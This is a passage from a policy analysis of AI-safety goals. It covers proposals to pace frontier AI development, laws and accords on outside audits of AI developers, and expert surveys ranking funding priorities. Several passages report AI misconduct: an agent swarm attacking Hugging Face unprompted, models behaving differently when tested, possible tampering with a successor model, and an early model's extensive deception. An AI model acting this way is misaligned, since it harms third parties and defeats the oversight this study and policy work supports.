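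In late July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter that took a similar position (reprinted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). The signatories wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then improve faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Zvi points out that they were asking for preparation for a slowdown, and did not have to want one yet. Dean Ball of OpenAI signed but said he did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary.

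Preparing an option is much less likely to do harm than using it, though a government that has the tools may use them badly. The number of signatures is weaker evidence than it looks. According to a count Zvi quotes, about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of those at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, but the signatories included several of the companies' most senior scientists.

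The letter was addressed to a government because no company wanted to slow down by itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by not cooperating, although all would gain if everyone cooperated. Getting one cautious company to slow down is therefore a different intermediate goal from getting all frontier developers to slow down, and one could easily reduce risk while the other increases it. If only one company slows down, a less careful one may take the lead.

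In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for an actual slowdown (Amodei, 2026). His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). His second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm with similar flaws and greater abilities could take over the entire internet.

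He argued that slowing down could give developers an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability. If they spent that time on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* makes the same basic argument, that developers need enough time at each stage to make sure the next generation of systems will not destroy humanity.

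Amodei did not think this argument would have worked in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone significantly, so researchers would have had little to study during a delay. He compared studying them to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. If he is right, whether the same goal reduces or increases risk can change within three years, and a funder who settled that question in 2023 would have to reconsider it.

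Amodei's follow-up essay of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), set out principles for legislation. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* lists five, including placing independent evaluators inside the companies and a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days meant to prevent a model from building its own successor without human involvement. Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period for itself, during which it will not use a new frontier model for research on improving later ones. It also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to alignment and safety.

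Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days absurdly short. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, would follow once full self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six of the length Amodei wants in law would total 360 to 540 days, which is at least close to his extra year or two. But these totals are upper limits, because a company could keep doing research with its older models while it waited.

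### China and the length of the lead

One objection to slowing American companies is that it could give China an advantage. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) cites Amodei's estimate that American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A delay of a year or two would erase that lead, so Amodei's plan works only if China also slows down or the lead grows.

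The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes the co-founder's plan to seek coordination with authoritarian governments, which is his third step, and to keep China behind in the meantime. His proposals for keeping China behind include restrictions on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft of models, and measures against distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one.

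These proposals may interfere with each other. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly. That reaction is understandable, since the plan includes withholding chips. A commentary from Fudan University, *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), had already pointed out that Anthropic issued an earlier warning days after it reportedly filed to go public. Anthropic's motives affect whether anyone in Beijing will believe the offer, though not whether slowing down would reduce the risk. Alberto thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the Western lead, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's estimate.

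Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, disagrees with Amodei about how long a slowdown is needed. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing.

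Part of this disagreement is about how hard safety is. Zvi observes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei has to believe excellent operations and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose criticism of the July letter Zvi reprints, thinks human security measures will be futile once recursive self-improvement begins in earnest. If Soares is right, a year spent on better security would achieve almost nothing.

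### The costs of a slowdown

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so by his own account a delay would lead to more deaths. As a rough calculation, suppose that sufficiently advanced AI could prevent half of the 60 million or so deaths each year, and that a slowdown postponed this by one year. Thirty million more people would then die. With about 8 billion people alive, cutting the chance of human extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation. On these assumptions, the slowdown would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by more than about 0.4 of a percentage point. Anyone who also counts future generations would accept a much smaller reduction.

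The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes a form of pacing that should cost less. Regulators would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed that threshold, regulators would give it incentives to shift staff and computing power to safety research or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Capabilities might still improve much faster than they did in 2026.

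Any such scheme gives somebody power over the companies. In a reaction reported by Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei doesn't say how to keep the regulators in check. He also expects the leading companies, which can afford the most lawyers, to write the rules and shut out newcomers. The Institute for Progress shares some of this worry but thinks doing nothing is also risky, because if a crisis came without any preparation, politicians might adopt a crude policy. Its example is a proposed ban on AI data centres, which would slow AI research but also prevent people from using new computing power for anything else.

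### The evidence, and who could enforce a slowdown

The Institute for Progress also examined the reasoning behind the July letter and found evidence that companies are making rapid progress towards automating AI research. It cites a forecast by the research organisation METR that AI will have automated more than 99 per cent of AI research and development tasks by 2032. It is less clear whether automation is already making AI improve faster. Anthropic's own tests suggested a new, steeper trend, but independent measurements by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. Experts at a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, disagreed about how likely AI research was to become highly automated.

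The institute judged the claim of serious danger plausible but hard to evaluate. It concluded that the value of pacing depends entirely on how governments carry it out. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues write that they "aren't certain whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides", so they recommend only preparations that should do some good, or little harm, even if the risks turn out to be small.

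One aim of Fist and Khan's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* is to extend the American lead over China, to allow more time for managing the risks. A reader objected that this would presumably mean continuing to accelerate research inside American companies. The objection is only partly right, because many of the proposals, such as stricter chip controls, would hold China back instead. But the Institute for Progress also recommends ensuring enough electricity and data centres for American AI, which is close to the "US boosting" that Muehlhauser had turned against.

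An international slowdown would require verification, which means that countries that distrust each other would need ways to check how each other's chips are being used without learning each other's secrets. Fist and colleagues say that no such technology is mature and that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people are working on it. The AI Futures Project, on whose blog Lifland writes, thinks the US government could already make American companies slow down with almost no preparation. If both claims are true, a unilateral American slowdown is the easiest kind to achieve but also the most likely to let China take the lead, and a funder who considered only how achievable a goal is would choose it.

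The US government has so far shown little interest in either kind. President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal and, according to Alberto, said that "whoever wins AI wins". But his administration had restricted particular models that summer. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of one of its own. Limits on release can protect the public from misuse, but they don't by themselves stop a company from using a model internally to build the next one.

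Some members of Congress want to go much further than Amodei. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei rejects even a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Democrats are due to take control of Congress in January 2027, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026). That may help such bills reach a vote, but Trump could still veto them. The same report says Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing frontier models after September, and Google released four between mid-October and 18 November. Nothing like a joint slowdown had begun by the start of December 2026.

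### Which premises decide the sign

Zvi argues in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that much of the disagreement about slowing AI down comes from different expectations of how fast it would otherwise improve. That speed largely determines how much risk there is to reduce. Whether a slowdown would reduce that risk depends on what developers could achieve with the extra time, whether they would keep their lead, and how careful their rivals are.

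To see how these premises interact, suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent without a slowdown. A year's slowdown cuts it to 7 per cent if American companies stay ahead, because they use the time well, but raises it to 14 per cent if a less careful rival overtakes them. Since the possible gain is 3 percentage points and the possible harm is 4, slowing down reduces the risk as long as the chance of losing the lead is below about 43 per cent.

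If Lifland is right that safety needs many years, a one-year slowdown might gain only half a point, and the chance of losing the lead would have to be below 11 per cent. This gives him good reason to put an agreement with China first, since it would allow a longer slowdown and make either side less likely to race ahead. But if Chinese developers would be just as careful as American ones, being overtaken would not increase the risk of an accident, and most of this objection to slowing down would no longer apply.

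Now suppose that AI would improve only gradually in any case, and that all these risks are a tenth as large. A year's slowdown that kept the lead would cut the chance of a catastrophe by 0.3 percentage points. By the earlier calculation, that would save 24 million lives in expectation, but 30 million people would die because cures were delayed. The slowdown would still make a catastrophe less likely, but someone who counted only people alive today should oppose it.

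## From a goal to the measures that serve it: outside scrutiny of AI developers

A funder who has decided that an intermediate goal would probably reduce the risk still has to find a measure that would achieve it. One widely shared goal is for people independent of frontier AI developers to examine the developers' models and safety practices. Developers do much of the safety testing themselves, even though a bad result could delay a product they want to sell. An outsider has less reason to ignore problems and may notice some that the company's staff have missed.

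This goal can lead to very different interventions. A legislature could require companies to hire auditors, send in its own inspectors, or only license the people who offer audits. The auditors or inspectors could test a finished model, check the company's records against its promises, or work alongside its staff while they train the next model. In 2026, two American states, the White House and the companies each tried a different form of outside scrutiny.

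### Laws in Illinois, California and Europe

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed an AI safety bill on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that California and New York already had laws imposing safety and reporting duties on large AI developers. Illinois went further by requiring them to hire an independent auditor every year.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires outside audits of developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. From 1 January 2028, each must publish and follow its own framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and have a third party check every year whether it has met the act's requirements for frameworks and reports. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest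 in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result.

The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the job, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The state's attorney general can sue a company that has broken its own framework for a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one, but the act gives no one the power to stop a release.

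An Illinois audit is therefore mainly a check on whether a company keeps its promises. The framework has to define thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the company chooses them. A developer could pass with lax thresholds but face a penalty for sometimes missing strict ones, which gives it a reason to promise less. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

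California's two laws, both dated 9 September 2026, deal with the auditors instead. SB 813 gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for approving "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the law as the first framework of its kind in the United States. But the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), explicitly makes audits voluntary. If someone sues a company over harm from its AI, an earlier audit that met the state's standards is relevant to the case but doesn't decide it.

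The other law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. According to the legislative summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the register must open by 1 January 2029, and from that date anyone selling or conducting the audits it covers must be registered. Members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Both Californian laws may make good auditors easier to recognise, but those auditors will have something to examine only if another law requires an audit or a company chooses to have one.

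Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, one that can perform many different tasks. It may do so when a developer's documents don't show whether the developer is complying with the Act, or to investigate a Europe-wide risk. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. It can then tell the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

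The Commission can enforce these rules from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the limit is €300 million, roughly a hundred times the highest Illinois penalty for a single violation. But the Commission is not required to evaluate any particular developer, whereas Illinois requires an annual audit.

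### The White House Accord and the embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its main promises. Each company is to control what its models can do, have an internal team check those controls, and work with an external auditor or evaluator who assesses them independently. A board committee will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

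Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. One company could give its auditor a week with some documents while another gives months with the models, and both could claim to have complied.

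The accord was still mostly a set of planned steps when the White House met the signatories on 3 December to set some dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim for their board committees to meet by then.

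Earlier, in mid-October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

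Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute publicly without revealing the redacted information. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic also plans a middle tier of evaluators, who would see more than SecureBio does and could publish without approval.

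OpenAI has promised a similar approach, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Reuters had reported that both companies sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets, and that Anthropic later became more open in negotiations. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and disclose any redactions and limits on access. Without these rights, an "embedded evaluator" might work inside the company and still learn or reveal little.

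Only the Illinois and European laws can force a developer to let an examiner in:

| Measure | Who must act | Who examines | Access | What can follow a bad finding | Start and legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | An auditor the developer hires | Materials needed to check compliance | Publication; a lawsuit and a penalty | 2028; binding |
| California SB 813 | A state agency | Auditors with state approval | No right of access | Courts may consider the audit | Criteria due by 2028; audits optional |
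| California AB 1405 | Auditors and a state agency | Registered auditors | Depends on the audit | Depends on the law behind the audit | 2029; binding on auditors |
| EU AI Act | Developers, if the Commission evaluates them | The Commission or its experts | The model, including source code | Restriction or withdrawal; fines | August 2026; binding |
| White House Accord | Six signatories | An auditor each company chooses | Up to the company | The board committee should ensure a remedy | Auditors due by end of 2026; voluntary |
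| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Anthropic | METR | Close to that of internal risk staff | Publication; Anthropic decides the rest | October 2026; voluntary |
| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | OpenAI | Evaluators OpenAI chooses | Similar approach promised | Depends on the terms | Promised in 2026; voluntary |

### Where scrutiny can break down

Outside scrutiny makes a model safer only if the examiners look where a fault is and find it, and the developer then corrects it. Suppose, hypothetically, that the examiners' access covers 60 per cent of serious faults, they find half of those, and the developer corrects 80 per cent of what they report. Scrutiny would then remove 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 24 per cent of serious faults.

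If extra staff raised the share that examiners find from 50 to 75 per cent, the total would rise from 24 to 36 per cent. But if the developer corrected only 10 per cent of what they reported, the same extra staff would raise the total from 3 to 4.5 per cent. Money spent on more examiners would therefore raise the total eight times as much at the company that acts on their reports.

Letting a developer choose its own auditor can weaken the audit. The act that the Illinois General Assembly passed bans fees that depend on an audit's result, but it doesn't stop a company from changing its auditor every year, so an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. Suppose five auditors could do the job, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of reporting a particular fault. The chance that at least one of them would let it pass is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. A company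 that could sound out all five beforehand would probably find that one.

California also lets the company under assessment pay its assessor. An earlier draft of AB 1405 would have banned auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, but according to CalMatters' summary, the final law only bans them from seeking or accepting one during the audit. In *Schellman CEO*, a commentary on what its headline calls a giant loophole in the White House Accord, Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors. It is a good question, though her firm sells such assessments and she has a commercial interest in the answer. A state could avoid part of the problem by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a levy on developers. Illinois will charge developers for the cost of administering its act.

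Access can also be too narrow. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons why this isn't enough. A company may have used the model internally long before its release, and a misaligned model could have done harm during that time, for example by tampering with its successor. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of a model, and testing the model reveals little about those. Some models can also tell when they are in a test, so they may behave differently outside it.

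Apollo, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the problem behind July's attack on Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo would gain from wider access because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but its argument is convincing whoever does the evaluating. Illinois's act deals with part of the problem. Developers' frameworks must cover internal use, and developers must send the state summaries of the risks from that use, normally every three months. But the act entitles auditors to "materials" and doesn't mention letting them run tests on a model.

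Even when outside examiners have enough access, there may be too few of them to use it fully. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that six people cannot audit a frontier lab. They would have to read internal risk reviews, training records and incident reports while designing their own tests, and they would leave some of the material unread. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, but Krell objects that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners with decades of practice behind them. John Strand, who owns another security firm, was delighted by the announcement. Both could be right, since six people with wide access may find important faults and still miss many others.

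The shortage would get worse if the other signatories of the accord copied Anthropic. With six evaluators each, the six companies would need 36 people who understand frontier models well and have no stake in the company they examine. Illinois will need auditors with similar knowledge from 2028. A funder who wants more outside scrutiny may achieve more by training such people than by campaigning for another law that requires them.

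Even a correct finding may not change what a developer does. SB 813 creates no liability merely for failing to meet one of its standards. METR can publish a warning, but only Anthropic can decide to delay a model because of it. Under the accord, members of a company's own board judge whether it has fixed a problem. In Illinois, a first penalty would be less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for even the smallest developer the act covers. Publishing a finding may still put some pressure on a developer if customers, employees or legislators react to it.

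Voluntary measures, and some compulsory ones, can also disappear. President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government, and President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that an order of 2 June 2026 brought back review before release, but as a voluntary framework. No such order was in force for almost 17 months, though some developers kept cooperating with government testers.

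Anthropic could likewise end METR's access, and any company could abandon the accord, though there is some legal pressure against doing so. *What's In A Name?* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that voluntary commitments can over time shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that never made them. A company that dropped a safeguard its competitors had kept might find it harder to defend itself in court after an accident. A statute is more secure because a legislature has to vote to repeal it. The Illinois act lets developers follow a federal standard instead, but only one with substantially equivalent or stricter audits.

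### Examinations, corrections and lower risk

Evidence about outside scrutiny can show that outsiders carried out examinations, that they found faults and the developer corrected them, or that the risk of a catastrophe fell. Each kind of evidence is harder to obtain than the one before, and more valuable.

Examinations are easy to count. Anthropic says that it worked with METR on several reviews of its risk reports in the year before the October announcement. According to Reuters, SecureBio had published a pilot review of one report before it began work on the next. The Illinois audits have not begun, but when they do, the number of examinations will jump whether or not any model becomes safer.

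A correction prompted by an outside finding is better evidence that scrutiny works. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, had found two security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, so the finding clearly changed a safeguard. OpenAI had already released the product with these weaknesses, so without the government's testers it would probably have fixed them later, perhaps after an attack.

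In another case from 2025, it is less clear whether outside testing changed what the developer did. Apollo tested an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 and found so much deception that it advised the company not to deploy that version, even internally. Anthropic released a later version, which it said behaved much better. But it also said that its own testers had seen similar behaviour in early versions. Apollo's advice may have led Anthropic to treat the problem as more urgent, or Anthropic might have done the same without it.

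The US government's restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in the summer of 2026 are good evidence that a government can hold back a model, but weaker evidence that outside examiners found a fault that the company then corrected.

If inside and outside testers both keep records, they can estimate how many faults both groups missed. Suppose a company's staff find 40 faults and outsiders find 20, of which 10 are the same. The outsiders found a quarter of the faults the staff found. If they also found a quarter of all the faults in the system, there would be 80 in total. The two groups together found 50, so about 30 would remain. This estimate is too low if both groups search the same obvious places, as they probably would to some extent. Even so, a regulator would learn more from it than from the number of audits.

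Nobody has shown that outside scrutiny has reduced the risk of a catastrophe. It would do so only if the faults that developers corrected could contribute to one, and if developers kept testing just as carefully themselves instead of leaving the work to outsiders. Some corrections probably help. But the 2025 cases involve one product and one early version of a model, and they provide very little evidence about how outsiders would cope with a far more capable system.

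### Objections to outside audits

Audits cost money and take up safety staff's time. They also require a company to share information that, as Anthropic points out, could be commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. The Illinois act limits these burdens by exempting smaller developers from the audit and by allowing strict security rules for auditors. If an audit cost $5 million, which is only a guess, a developer at the $500 million threshold would spend 1 per cent of its revenue on it. That seems reasonable if the audit often leads to corrections, but high if it only confirms that the company has the right documents.

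If the same guess is right, the penalties for skipping audits could be smaller than the cost of having them. A developer that had no audit for three years would owe at most $1 million for the first year and $3 million for each of the next two, if each year counted as one violation. The total of $7 million is less than half the $15 million it would have spent on three audits. The developer might also face penalties for failing to publish the reports, and the bad publicity could cost it more than the fine. But a developer that feared what an auditor would find could still decide to skip the audits.

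A more serious objection is that audits could make things worse by giving false assurance. When a committee of California's legislature considered an earlier draft of AB 1405, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature. According to Citizen Portal's summary of the hearing, she argued that AI auditing lacked objective standards and that, without clear standards, a register would promote audits of questionable quality. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, who supported the bill, replied that businesses could not work without audited financial statements and that registered auditors could build the same kind of public confidence in AI.

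The comparison with accounting supports Bennett at least as much as Ellerveld, because financial auditors can rely on detailed standards developed over decades, while AI auditors are still working out what a good test of a frontier model would be. California has also passed SB 813, which partly meets Bennett's objection because the criteria for approved auditors are due a year before the register. But approval is optional, and AB 1405 will also register auditors who never apply for it.

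Whether false assurance outweighs the benefit depends on how many faults the audits remove and how people respond to a clean report. If audits led developers to correct half of all dangerous faults, but clean reports persuaded people to use AI in twice as many dangerous settings, the expected harm would stay the same. If audits removed only a tenth of the faults, an 11 per cent increase in dangerous use would cancel the benefit, so a weak audit that people trust could easily do more harm than good.

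One remedy is to make the limits of an audit as visible as its result. Illinois requires the report to describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed, and METR can tell the public when it disagrees with a redaction. An expert could use these details to judge how much to trust a clean report, but most customers will probably read only the summary, which the developer writes.

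Some critics fear that audits will entrench the largest companies. The Illinois bill passed the House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, and Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026) reports that AI companies backed it. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* adds that the California, New York and Illinois laws share a framework, which OpenAI endorsed as the basis for a de facto national standard. A company might support such a framework because the rules will burden future rivals, or simply because it prefers one set of rules to fifty. Supporters of audits should worry more about a third possibility, that the companies expect the rules to change very little.

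The revenue threshold addresses part of this objection, since a start-up with little income needs no Illinois audit. But it doesn't help a company that has just crossed it, which must start having audits 90 days after it first qualifies or in 2028, whichever is later. A $5 million audit would take 1 per cent of that company's revenue, but only 0.01 per cent of the revenue of a rival earning $50 billion. The state could reduce this difference by charging developers for audits in proportion to their revenue.

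Auditors can become entrenched too. AB 1405 conditionally exempts licensed accountants and accounting firms from some of its reporting and independence requirements. The exemption has a sensible reason, since the California Board of Accountancy already regulates them and must investigate complaints that the agency sends it. But the exemption gives established accounting firms an advantage over small groups of specialists, who may know much more about how frontier models fail.

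## How researchers list and rank candidate goals

Better assurance methods, a slowdown and outside scrutiny are only three of the goals a funder could support. To choose among goals, a funder needs a list of candidates and a way to rank them. Researchers have asked experts to rate goals, reviewed goals one at a time, proposed maps that connect aims to actions, and reasoned backwards from the period when the most important decisions about AI will be made.

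### Asking experts what they would fund

In October and November 2022, Rethink Priorities sent its survey, which Open Philanthropy had commissioned, to 229 people it had reason to think knew the field. The 107 who replied (47 per cent) saw 53 possible intermediate goals and said how they would feel about funding going to each. They could also suggest others. Rethink Priorities also asked for their theory of victory, how likely they thought an existential catastrophe from AI was, and when they expected transformative AI.

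These extra questions make the ratings more useful. Someone who expects transformative AI within five years will see little point in scholarships for people who need ten years to reach a senior post, while someone who expects it in 2060 may think scholarships are the best goal on the list. An analyst who has both their ratings and their forecasts can tell whether they disagree about scholarships or only about when transformative AI will arrive. A funder with a firm view on timing could look only at the ratings of people who share it.

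The public announcement contains no ratings. Rethink Priorities put the results in an online folder, with a policy on how readers may share them, and at first people had to request access. MichaelA, a co-author of the survey, said he had approved every request, generally within a day. In July 2023 he opened the folder to anyone with the link, because his view of the risks and benefits had changed and the folder had apparently reached its limit on individual shares. The sharing policy still applies, which makes it harder to debate the ratings in public.

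A 47 per cent response rate is good for a survey of busy people, but the 122 who did not reply could still have changed the results. If 64 of the 107 respondents (60 per cent) favoured a goal, support among all 229 people could be anywhere from 28 per cent, if none of the others favoured it, to 81 per cent, if they all did. The true figure is probably much closer to 60 per cent, unless people who dislike this way of choosing goals were the least likely to answer.

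Small differences in rank would mean very little. If support for the 53 goals were spread evenly between 30 and 90 per cent, neighbouring goals would be just over one percentage point apart, while the usual margin of error for 107 answers is about nine points either way. Comparisons between two goals are somewhat more precise than that because the same people rate both, but a funder could still only sort the goals into a few broad groups.

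The answers would be just as ambiguous with a larger sample. A respondent might dislike funding a goal because achieving it would do harm, because nobody could achieve it, or because it already has enough money, and these reasons support quite different decisions. The answer also depends on whether the respondent imagines new money, which would let them favour every goal, or a fixed budget, which would require taking money from something else.

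Averages can also hide disagreement. On a scale from −2 to 2, a goal averages 0 if everyone considers it pointless, but also if half the respondents consider it excellent (2) and the other half disastrous (−2). A funder should drop the pointless goal, but might pay for research to resolve the disagreement about the disputed one.

### Why agreement is not a ranking

*New Survey*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), reported broad agreement among experts on what AI companies should do. The researchers, from GovAI, invited 92 experts from AI companies, academia and civil society, and 51 replied. Respondents rated how far they agreed with 50 statements about companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. On average, 85.2 per cent of respondents agreed that companies should adopt a given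 practice. A majority supported every practice but one, and only 4.5 per cent of the 2,285 ratings expressed disagreement.

A respondent can agree that companies should hire outside auditors, screen their customers and appoint a chief risk officer without having any view on which a company should do first. The five most popular practices, which included risk assessments before release and outside audits of models, all averaged about 1.8 or 1.9 on a scale that ends at 2. That leaves almost no room to show that one is more important than another.

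The ranking of the 50 practices is also a poor guide to what later mattered. Assessing models for internal use as carefully as models for release ranked 45th, yet the Illinois act of 2026 required developers to cover the risks of internal use. The practices closest to the White House Accord's outside auditor, board committee and internal checks ranked 3rd, 26th and 36th.

Schuett and colleagues point out that employees of AI companies, the experts closest to the technology, agreed with the practices more strongly on average than academics or people in civil society did. That is encouraging, but company staff may also find it easier to endorse practices that their employers already follow or could readily adopt. Of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named, 11 worked at Google DeepMind.

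A funder could still use such a survey to find goals that experts are unlikely to oppose. For example, 98 per cent of respondents supported outside audits. But the statement about audits did not specify who would choose the auditor, how much the auditor could see or what would happen after a bad result, and people have since disagreed about all three.

### Newer rankings of research, risks and policies

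O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, came closer to asking about value for money. They divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas. For each area, experts rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with two statements. The first, on importance, was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The second, on tractability, was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The researchers multiplied the two average scores to get a "promise" score of up to 25.

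Asking the two questions separately avoids some of the confusion of a single question about funding, which could give these areas middling scores and hide the reason. The experts rated eight areas as very important but beyond the reach of $10 million in two years. Several involved security engineering, such as protecting the supply chain for AI hardware and software. A small foundation might avoid these eight areas, while a government with far more money might start with them.

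However, the scores are based on very few answers. The researchers invited 515 people, and 53 rated at least one area. Research into how abilities emerge as models grow came first, with three ratings for importance, all of them 5, and four for tractability, which averaged 4.25. Its score was therefore

5.00 × 4.25 = 21.25.

If one more expert had rated its importance 3, its average importance rating would have fallen to 4.50 and its score to 19.13, tying it with the area in fifth place. O'Brien and colleagues call their results directional.

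Most invitations went to people who had written key papers in the areas on the list, and respondents rated only the areas they knew. This helps get informed answers, but researchers tend to choose areas they think are important, and they may benefit if those areas get more funding, so it is not very surprising that 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable.

The researchers left out governance to keep to one type of work. Their ranking cannot help a funder decide whether assurance is a better goal than tracking chips, but it could help one who has already chosen assurance, since six of the top ten areas concern better evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

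*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger panel, but ranked risks instead of goals. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and can revise their answers after seeing the others' anonymous answers and reasons. The study began in September 2025 with 272 experts, of whom 214 completed all three rounds. Each expert assessed only the risks they knew about from a list of 24. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

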